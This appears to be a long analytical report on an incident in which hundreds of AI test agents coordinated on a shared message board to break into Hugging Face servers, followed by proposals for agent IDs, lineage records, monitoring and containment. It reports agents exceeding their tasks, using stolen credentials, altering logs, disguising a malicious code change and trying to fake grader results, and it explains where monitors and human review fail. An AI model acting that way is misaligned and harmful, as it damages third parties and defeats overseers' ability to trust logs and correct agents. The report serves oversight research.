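The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

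If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents in the test used the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use it when they could reason for longer. To Hugging Face, the 700 attackers looked like one agent. Its first disclosure blamed "an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

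### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the first board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the crash on 4 July, responders found and fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator control. But the leaders of the response did not learn of the board or see why it mattered, so OpenAI restarted the tests without addressing the agents' habit of communicating through whatever system they shared.

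Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack on its systems. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI asked it, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected. The alert at OpenAI two days later came from a different attack, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's research systems. While investigating that attack, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

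OpenAI used programs to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the monitoring now in place would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they had an advantage they would not have against a new kind of misbehaviour. In addition, the people who received the June alert let the run continue. When an alert is in the most severe category, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

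No agent is known to have told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so, but none tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no user to tell. Others posted their concerns on the message board used by the other attackers.

The agents also interfered with the records that overseers would need. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that the record of a command or its result did not match what the agent had done. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI's technical report states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant different logs. Either way, an overseer cannot treat a log as independent evidence if the agent can alter what goes into it.

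The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, although the same model had taken part in the attack. In one transcript, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first AI analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues warn that such summaries may have made the agents look more innocent, or better coordinated, than they were.

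### A check that OpenAI never ran

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

Many of these tasks may have no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken through the specified weakness. That would be at least 269 tasks, but only 198 had not been solved by any model. If the estimate is right, models must have scored on some of the impossible tasks by other routes. They could do this because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag.

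Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that a second check would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already showed the flag. They then spent days looking for ways to fake a legitimate solution or edit the record. OpenAI concludes that they did this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

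The two investigations disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. They had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
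| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset their target | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

A model assigned each agent one main motive, although an agent could have several. It classified about 60% as wanting to understand the grader and about 30% as wanting solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI could partly address the desire for solutions or records by hiding solutions better, but this would not have changed the desire to understand the grader, which came from a false belief about how OpenAI would score the work.

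An agent responds to the reward it expects, which can differ from the reward its developer set. The agents expected to fail if they were caught cheating, and they expected no credit for reporting that a task was impossible. In that position, a stricter grader gives an agent more reason to hide its cheating. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, but it has not yet shown that this would prevent a similar incident.

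Earlier training had also rewarded some of the habits behind the attack. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects the models carried over what they learned from authorised training in teamwork.

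That explanation is OpenAI's own. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded this question.

### Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures

The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the first agent gave it a file of findings. The second agent became one of the group's main coordinators. It sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

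The agents made up rules as they ran into problems. By the evening of 9 July, the main list of messages had grown unwieldy, and one agent created a separate mailbox for its own messages, but none of the agents used it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and this time others copied it.

To avoid disrupting each other's work, agents named owners for shared projects and posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop an action. When the owner of one project stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no veto and went ahead.

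On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then started adding digital signatures, which let a reader check that messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed for this check, and the group had sent 429 signed messages. These were a tiny share of the traffic, but the agents had introduced the safeguard themselves within a day.

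The group could also run experiments that would have been useless to a lone agent. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it normally learns nothing about the grader afterward. One agent arranged for part of the grader's command to reach the board after the agent had submitted. Others risked their own tasks so that the group could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget and pressed them to volunteer.

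Some poisoned agents gave up little in these sacrifices, because they thought their scores were already lost. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But that agent still had a very large budget and had hesitated until others urged it on. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, which may also explain their willingness to help.

Despite this organisation, the group was not especially efficient. Agents overwrote each other's files, ignored requests to pause and acted on bad predictions about when their machines would restart. When many of them suddenly stopped on 12 July, the group still had not found a general way past the imagined check. The 11 most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by then, and the investigators do not know why.

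The group's rules mostly protected its own projects. One agent found credentials for a cloud service and took the absence of a "HOLD" as permission to try them. Another doubted whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Neither of these two had any authority over Hugging Face, but the agents often treated approval on the board as if it were sufficient.

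### The agents that refused

About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, but most of them should not be counted as refusing, because many had probably finished or crashed before it began. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% took part.

Some agents refused to join the attack. One saw that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won’t." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Far more often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it."

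An agent that objected on the board could stop another agent's plan as well as decline to act itself. One agent gained access to an email account and asked the group whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was also the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first extracted data from its servers. So an agent could refuse to deceive a person while playing a leading part in a break-in, and testing for one of these behaviors would have been a poor guide to the other.

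Individual refusals did little to slow the attack because the agents shared their results. Once one agent had posted a working method, any agent willing to continue could use it, even if dozens of others refused.

### A collective, a swarm or an accident?

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". OpenAI's shorter account also uses "swarm" and "ecosystem". Some of this language came from the agents, which called themselves a swarm or a collective. Wijk and colleagues often put "collective" in quotation marks. Willison (2026), a software developer, files the incident under "accidental-cyberattacks" on his blog. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

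"Collective" reasonably describes agents that divided up work and kept shared notes, as long as it does not imply a single mind or purpose. "Accidental" fits OpenAI's role, since nobody there ordered the attack, but it fits the agents less well because many knew they were exceeding their instructions. "Civilisation" would overstate what happened, because the main board lasted less than two weeks and its users were mostly instances of one model that researchers had started for a test.

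OpenAI's "ecosystem" also differs from the ecosystem scenario of Müller and his co-authors. People chose the models and started the agents. OpenAI's report does not describe any agent launching a copy of itself or moving its model's weights to another machine. Unlike the self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues imagine, these agents did not pay for their own computing power.

Information passed from earlier agents to later ones. Agents that arrived after 13 July found the board and adopted message signing. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the server. This was not inheritance in the evolutionary sense, because the later agents did not descend from the earlier ones. Agents also did not leave more successors by contributing more to the group. The closest thing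 to selection happened in training, where rewards had strengthened certain habits in a model's weights.

The incident is also a single case from one company, in a test with reduced safeguards, unusually large budgets and many tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. That might be too few to sustain an attack, but the main board began with a message from a single agent, so those seven might also have recruited others. A rate measured one agent at a time does not show which would have happened.

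## How can a population of agents be identified and monitored?

To Hugging Face, the 700 agents that attacked it in July looked like one, and OpenAI took nine days to link the attack to its own test. A better system would let an overseer start with one suspicious action and find the agent behind it, the person or company responsible, the other agents involved, and a way to stop them all. That requires six things:

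- an ID for each instance
- a link from the ID to an accountable party
- a record of the instance's parent and of what it inherited
- a log of its messages and actions
- a way to spot patterns across the group
- a way to contain the group

AI companies already log and stop many of their own agents. Most other methods for identifying and monitoring agents are proposals that nobody has tested on a running population.

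### Infrastructure outside the agents

Even if a developer trains an agent to obey the law, a company dealing with that agent may not know who is accountable if the agent breaks the law. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem to road safety. Driving lessons improve the driver, while traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras work regardless of who is driving. They call the equivalent of these road systems "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents deal with people, institutions and each other. Agent infrastructure has three functions, each served by several mechanisms.

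| Function | Mechanism | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Tie an agent or its actions to a legal person |
| | Certification | Let someone make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| | Agent IDs | Identify an instance and link to information about it |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic to a website separate from everyone else's |
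| | Oversight layers | Let a user or another person step in |
| | Inter-agent communication | Help groups of agents work together |
| | Commitment devices | Enforce promises between agents |
| Response | Incident reporting | Let people and agents report problems |
| | Rollbacks | Void or undo what an agent has done |

Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn others not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as web browsers warn people about sites without a secure connection. This would give owners a reason to have their agents certified, but only if the agents need something from someone who checks for certification. That incentive may be weaker for agents like those on the July message board, which could get a lot done by dealing with each other.

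### Giving each instance an ID

A model's name is not specific enough to identify an agent, because two instances of one model can have different users, tools and memories. Chan and colleagues compare an instance to a running program, which gets its own process number from the operating system. An agent ID would similarly label a single instance, and would also hold information about it, such as its certificates.

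A server usually recognises an agent by its password or access key, so it can't distinguish agents that share one. If the payroll firm gives 100 copies the same database password, the database log records all their activity under one user. An engineer can't tell which copy deleted a table, and can only lock that copy out by locking out the other 99. Giving each copy its own password only partly solves this, because agents can pass passwords on, as the agents in July did with Hugging Face credentials.

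Each agent's ID also has to stay unique when the agent is copied. If an agent keeps its ID in its working notes, a copy starts with the same ID, and the log again shows two agents as one. It would be safer if the program that launches instances gave each one its own short-lived key and stored the key where the agent can't read it. But this doesn't cover copies that an agent starts on someone else's machine, because that program doesn't launch them.

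Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) set out a fuller proposal, based on an August workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. They want IDs to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Existing and proposed technical standards support parts of the proposal, such as verifiable claims about an agent and permissions that its owner can withdraw. The three authors call these efforts early-stage and report no trial of their proposal.

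### Finding the party responsible

Chan and colleagues describe identity binding as establishing who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent. Banks and websites routinely do the first step, although many website accounts lead only to a pseudonym. There is no comparable system for agents dealing with each other, or for parties other than the user who take on responsibility for an agent, such as insurers.

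Linking an agent securely to its owner is harder. A developer could attach the owner's identity to whatever the agent produces, as hidden data or a watermark, but people can strip out the data and may be able to remove the watermark. This approach would also reveal the owner to everyone the agent deals with. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could instead hold the identity and reveal it when there is good reason, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

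In the workshop's design, an owner registers an agent with an independent registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier, which works like a licence plate. A shop or bank that deals with the agent sees the identifier and can ask the registry to trace it if something goes wrong. The registry also holds a profile listing the agent's underlying model, its principal, what it may do and who gave permission. Checking is optional, so a shop selling socks might ignore the identifier, while a bank might demand proof that the agent is authorised to move a large sum.

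Even a careful registry reduces privacy. It collects data on what people use agents for, and somebody could steal or misuse that data. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, so they don't recommend identity binding for every use of agents. But full anonymity lets one person pose as thousands. They cite a man who made more than $10 million in Spotify royalties by automating both the creation and the streaming of music.

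Registration doesn't cover agents whose owners never register them. Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights on their own machine, and an escaped copy may have no owner willing to claim it. Hadfield and colleagues would therefore ask for ID when an agent tries to do something that could lead to serious harm, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or ordering the synthesis of biological material.

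The RepliBench tests of 2025 give this idea some support. Models in the tests could rent servers but failed simulated versions of the identity checks used by financial firms. If companies that rent out AI chips made similar checks, an unregistered copy would face them when it tried to get more computing power. Better image generators could weaken the checks, and cryptocurrency offers a way to pay without them. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This wouldn't stop someone who downloads a model and trains the refusal away.

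*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent without registering every agent in advance. It relies on "canaries", distinctive pieces of content placed where a suspect agent will read them. The company that supplies the model can then look for the canary in what its customers' agents have processed. In tests on real agents, canaries made of particular words worked almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide. Canaries that carry their signal in the meaning of a passage also survived paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task. The method only works if the supplier can see what the agent processes, so it is little use against an agent running on downloaded weights on a private machine.

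### Recording what each copy inherited

Unlike a person, who keeps one identity for life, an agent can split into different versions, produce identical copies or merge with another agent. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want an ID system to track which agents descend from which, and what each one is permitted to do.

Such a record would have helped the payroll firm when one hasty agent among 100 began to multiply. After seven rounds, 128 of its 227 agents carried the hasty note, all descended from a single ancestor. An engineer who caught one of them skipping tests could have traced it back to that ancestor and listed all the others. Without the record, the engineer would have had to read the notes of all 227 agents and know what to look for.

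The most detailed list of what to record comes from Rana and Singh, in their July 2026 letter to *PNAS*. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for instructions, stored memories, tools, add-on weights, merged models, the models that supply rewards in training, and deployment settings. They also propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would look for an evolutionary loop in the whole system around a model. An assessor would check five properties:

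- whether the system can start new instances by itself
- whether its instructions, memories, tools, code or policies persist and pass to successors
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself, further training or merging with other models
- whether rewards, benchmarks, popularity, market success, survival or evasion favour some variants
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an organisation's procedures

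Release would depend on six conditions. The agent must not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in a restricted environment, and each variant must carry a revocable digital signature. An independent system must log high-risk uses of tools. The developer must also run shutdown tests, specified in advance, to check that the agent still accepts correction in situations unlike its training.

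Nobody has tested this assessment, and the letter contains no data. The assessment would also be hard to apply, because many useful agents would have all five properties. The payroll firm's coding agent does, since it launches copies, passes on notes, revises them, competes for computing time and uses a command line. An assessor would therefore need to know how much of each property is too much. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but none of their six conditions contains a number.

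Lineage records also don't show what an agent picks up from agents other than its ancestors. In July, agents on one research model used keys and code left by unrelated agents on another. Lineage records would have shown no connection between them. To catch this, a developer would need to record what each agent reads as well as what it inherits, which would mean collecting far more data and more of other people's private information.

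### Who reads the logs?

AI companies have gone furthest with logging, at least for agents they use internally. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford and the risk-management organisation SaferAI, reconstructs from public documents how a typical leading developer oversees its internal coding agents. According to the paper, OpenAI reported monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. An AI model reads each conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, and its review arrives after about 30 minutes. Anthropic used two layers of automatic filtering, after which people read roughly 30 summaries a week.

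Those figures date from the spring. By August, people at Anthropic were reading about 50 transcripts a week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests such monitors for AI companies, calculates that this is about one in every one or two million. Anthropic's automatic system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so its main internal platform must produce 50 to 100 million a week. At OpenAI, the published numbers imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding runs go to further review.

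Human reviewers read only the few cases that several automatic filters have judged most worrying. A random sample that small would be of little use, but this system could still work well if the filters rarely discard a serious case. Nobody outside the companies knows how often that happens. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively test its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

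Pistillo and colleagues propose to measure how well oversight works by planting faults, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Apollo has run such tests on automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published one that includes the human reviewers. The results would probably make oversight look better than it is, since people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

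Even high coverage can leave a lot of activity unmonitored. Anthropic's numbers imply a volume at which an unmonitored 0.1% would be 50,000 to 100,000 transcripts a week. OpenAI's 99.9% applied to internal coding, while the July attack came out of cybersecurity tests that this kind of monitoring did not cover. Agents can also add to the unmonitored activity themselves. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of agents that launched deployments with monitoring turned off.

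In early 2026, as part of a wider study, METR examined monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any person knowing about them, and may have had a reason to do so. The report came out before the July incident, which makes this judgement more credible.

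Adding another monitor may help less than it appears to. If two monitors each miss 10% of serious cases, together they miss only 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% when they run on the same model and miss the same cases. The problem is worse if the monitors also share a model with the agents they watch.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how oversight could decay without anyone deciding to weaken it. A team might drop an alert that has never caught anything, allow one more exception to a rule, or keep the same review requirements while the agents' output doubles. Each choice is sensible but weakens the safeguards. When a company switches to a new model, its monitors stay tuned to the old one until somebody updates them, and if all the agents share one model, they all change on the same day.

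Human reviewers may also be less independent than they seem. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who has read the explanation tends to check whether the code fits it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people, 86% of the time, chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. The figure would be stronger evidence with a comparison to people who had no such agent, but it suggests that human approval can be a weak check.

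Carlucci and colleagues based all their scenarios on descriptions of how oversight should work, and have not confirmed that any of the scenarios happens in practice. They recommend that companies publish summary figures on coverage, delays and exceptions, and give an auditor the full data in confidence.

### Seeing the group

A monitor that reads transcripts one at a time can miss what a group of agents is doing, even if it reads each one perfectly. Suppose the payroll firm's monitor raises an alert when an agent opens more than 100 salary records in a day. If 200 copies open 50 records each, they can collect 10,000 without an alert. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI's monitor has caught agents doing something related, calling other instances of the same model to get around a restriction. Each of those transcripts might look harmless on its own.

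The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform form about 450 million pairs, too many to compare one by one. Monitoring totals takes less work, such as the number of records that all descendants of one agent have opened, or the traffic on a server that many agents share. To calculate totals for an agent's descendants, the firm needs the IDs and lineage records from the earlier steps.

Communication between agents is a poor warning sign by itself, because developers often want it. For example, Anthropic's nine research agents shared findings in a forum that people had set up for them. Anthropic has argued that its agents can communicate only through text channels that it monitors, but it has conceded that models will find channels it doesn't monitor.

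These problems grow when the agents belong to different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond and colleagues' classification, and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop on this in Paris in 2026. It brought together 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published on 2 September, sets out five areas for action from the memo that followed:

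- **Identify:** create standard agent IDs, registries of models, and other infrastructure for tracing who is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave when they meet other systems, including whether they fight, collude or give in to hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** watch continuously, and contain problems automatically at the speed at which AI systems act.
- **Report:** find and report incidents before they spread into wider failures.
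- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

These are recommendations, and nobody has tested them as a system. The first and third can also conflict. In the workshop design by Hadfield and colleagues, the registry's identifiers are "pairwise". In existing login systems, this means each website receives a different identifier for the same user, so websites can't combine their records. If agent registries did the same, a lineage that attacked ten companies could look like ten unrelated agents. Only the registry could connect them, and it would need a reason to look and the authority to do so.

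The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists research that the foundation wants to fund. This includes ways to detect collusion, such as messages hidden in innocent-looking text, when an overseer sees only part of what the agents say and do. The foundation also wants tools that trace a failure to a particular agent, exchange or chain of delegation, and that let people explore a population while it is running. Another goal is to test whether a group of agents can defeat controls designed for a single agent. Researchers have early results on several of these problems, but the list suggests that dependable versions of the basic tools do not yet exist.

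Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies publish regular "model deployment cards", which could include figures on escape attempts, coordination between agents and attempts at collusion. They think companies already have most of this data. That may be too optimistic in the case of collusion, since a company can count only the attempts it detects.

### Stopping the group in time

A monitor that reports after 30 minutes may be fast enough for one agent making one mistake, but it is much less useful against a growing population. The table illustrates this with an invented growth rate, in which the population starts with one unauthorised copy and doubles every ten minutes. The right-hand column adds a rule that at most one new copy can start each minute.

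| Time before anyone stops the copies | Copies with no limit | Copies with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 64 | 36 |
| 2 hours | 4,096 | 96 |
| 2 hours 48 minutes | about 114,000 | 144 |

The population grows eightfold before the 30-minute review arrives, so a reviewer who stops only the copy in the transcript leaves seven running. The last row matches the delay in a real incident. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent used an internet naming service to reach an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues report that a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. No copying took place in that incident. An instant monitor would have saved at most 15 of the 168 minutes, because most of the delay came after the human review had begun.

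Carlucci and colleagues class a late kill command as a hazard in itself. The command can be late because the signal is slow to reach the person in charge, or because that person knows what to do but has to wait for the organisation to decide. Public documents from AI companies name someone who can allow a model into temporary use before an audit is complete, but nobody whose job is to withdraw it. Companies may well have such a person and not say so. If a company has no such person, a staff member who sees an alert at night has to find out who can act on it while the agents keep running.

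A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to read. People would work faster in an emergency, but the risk of such a backlog is why the Foundation's memo calls for automatic containment. Some monitors can already block an action without waiting for a person. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that these generally block one action at a time, so an agent can keep looking for a way around the block.

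The Foundation's research list includes limits on how fast agents can act, and circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when it becomes unstable. In the table, a speed limit makes no difference in the first half hour, when there are few copies, but it prevents the explosive growth afterwards. It would also delay legitimate work, since a firm that wanted 1,000 copies for a large job would have to wait almost 17 hours. The limit applies only to copies that start through a system the firm controls.

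Stopping the agents does not undo what they have already done. Chan and colleagues suggest rollbacks, which would let a firm void an agent's decisions, such as a mistaken change to salaries. A firm can restore its own database this way, but it can't take back salary records that an agent has sent to someone else.

A company can stop every agent that depends on its servers by turning off the model, but this also stops the useful ones. No one can shut down a whole group this way if its members belong to several companies or run on downloaded weights. Each company can stop its own agents and each website can block the rest, but they need to know that they are dealing with the same group. At present, they would probably have to find that out by contacting one another directly.

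## Who should decide which agents are copied and kept?

A company that stops a group of agents still has to decide which of them to restart and which may make copies. At the payroll firm, the scheduler made that decision by favouring agents that finished early. Philosophers discussed who should decide long before such schedulers existed, although they were thinking of software as intelligent as a person. Recent proposals would give the decision to a central human authority, an automatic legal check, a panel that awards computing power, or the people who judge how agents behave.

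### A single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if minds ran as software and competed freely for resources. Evolution would favour the minds that left the most copies. If happiness, humour or conscious experience used computing power without helping a mind gain more, competition could largely eliminate them.

A country that tried to prevent this alone could fall behind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rules limit the growth of 99% of software minds to 10% a week, while the other 1% grow by 20%. The unrestricted minds become the majority in about a year. Bostrom concludes that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the bad outcome. He calls an authority able to enforce such a policy a "singleton", which might be a world government or a stable alliance.

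The main weakness is that an authority strong enough to steer evolution could also steer it badly, and no rival would remain to correct the mistake. The argument also assumes that the unrestricted 1% can get the computers they need. If the countries that impose limits made nearly all the world's AI chips, they could slow the growth of the unrestricted minds without governing them.

### Many copies of one tested mind

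Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how copying could make such an authority possible. An operator could exhaustively test one emulation (software that reproduces the working of a human brain), save its state and run any number of copies. Because experience might change a copy's values, the operator would delete each copy after a short time and start a fresh one from the saved state.

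Shulman calls a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism". He expects competition to favour such groups even if nobody plans it, because an employer could copy a worker at its most productive moment and delete the copy when it tired. These groups could also enforce treaties. Two countries that distrusted each other could set up inspection teams that included copies each side trusted. They could regularly restore the teams to a saved state so that the inspectors could not use what they learned against the country they inspected.

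Whether copies of one tested mind are safer than a mixture of different minds depends on how many flawed agents it takes to cause harm. Suppose every mind that passes the tests has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. Among 1,000 different minds, about ten would have one. Among 1,000 copies of a single mind, there is a 99% chance that none has a flaw and a 1% chance that all do. If one flawed agent can cause a disaster, the copies are much safer, because the mixture would almost certainly contain at least one flawed agent. If a disaster requires most of the agents to act together, the mixture is safer.

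Shulman acknowledges that the same method could staff the police and army of a permanent totalitarian state. He also describes a war in which retaliation would destroy 90% of the attacker's population. This would deter people who care about their own survival, but might not deter a superorganism that could replace its lost members.

AI agents already resemble Shulman's copies in one respect, because a developer can start each instance with the same tested weights and an empty notebook. The July incident at OpenAI shows a limit of this method. Replacing the agents would not have removed the messages, keys and code they had left for others on shared systems.

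### If the copies had rights

Shulman's method assumes that deleting a copy harms nobody, or that the copy accepts being deleted. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider software minds whose interests matter morally. Such minds might have a claim to public support and a vote, but they could multiply far faster than people.

Suppose a million people share a monthly fund of $1 billion, and each receives $1,000. A thousand digital minds then qualify for equal shares, and their number doubles every week. After ten weeks, each share falls to about $494, and after 20 weeks it is less than a dollar. A society could prevent this by favouring humans or by restricting the minds' reproduction. Restricting human reproduction in the same way today would violate a widely accepted freedom.

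Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules people would accept if humans could reproduce the way digital minds can. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably restrict its use. They might require parents to deposit enough money to support each child, or issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the law might make them share one vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that similar rules could be fair for digital minds.

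These rules limit how many copies are made, but they do not determine which kinds of mind are copied. A deposit would favour minds that earn a lot, so the population could still evolve towards whatever makes money. Under a quota, minds would compete to influence the people who hand out the permits.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a later list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman also cast doubt on consent. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all agree to their treatment. This is a serious objection to Shulman's earlier idea of a superorganism, because someone may have chosen or trained its minds to accept deletion.

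*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's list as too anthropomorphic, comparing it to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The criticism has some force when applied to copying. A few lasting duplicates can share a vote, but that rule is hard to apply to thousands of instances that each exist for a minute. Bostrom and Shulman consider it unclear whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree, so a firm has no settled moral rule for deleting today's agents.

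### Central human control

Recent proposals mostly treat agents as tools and focus on who can keep control of them. Müller and colleagues propose the strictest of these arrangements. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control, which must be "absolute and complete". They reason that any gap in this control will favour the systems best able to exploit it.

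The difficulty, in their view, is that developers breed AI for intelligence, which may make it harder to control. Suppose the payroll firm has 100 agents, 20 of which have learned to avoid its monitor. The firm finds 15 of these with a safety test and deletes them, leaving five evasive agents among the remaining 85. It then copies the ten agents with the highest scores. If evasion is unrelated to score, fewer than one of those ten will be evasive on average. If the evasive agents also score highest, all five are copied, and half of the next generation inherits the ability to avoid the monitor.

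The example also suggests two partial remedies. The firm could stop using a score that rewards evasion, or test the ten chosen parents much more thoroughly than it can test every agent. Neither would help with an evasive skill that no test could find. Boudry's objection that an agent can have an ability without being inclined to use it also matters here, because the danger depends on whether an agent uses the skill.

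Control over copying is also not enough to prevent harm. As far as anyone knows, humans controlled copying throughout the July attack, and the agents still did harm through the tools, messages and computing power they already had.

No institution has the authority that Müller and his co-authors describe. A company can control copying on its own servers, but it does not control other companies' agents, and anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it without asking.

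### Registration and legal checks at machine speed

A human official could not approve every copy in a population that doubles in minutes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software apply the law before an agent acts. The proposed design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is meant to establish who is legally responsible for an agent and what authority that person has given it, which an ordinary login does not do.

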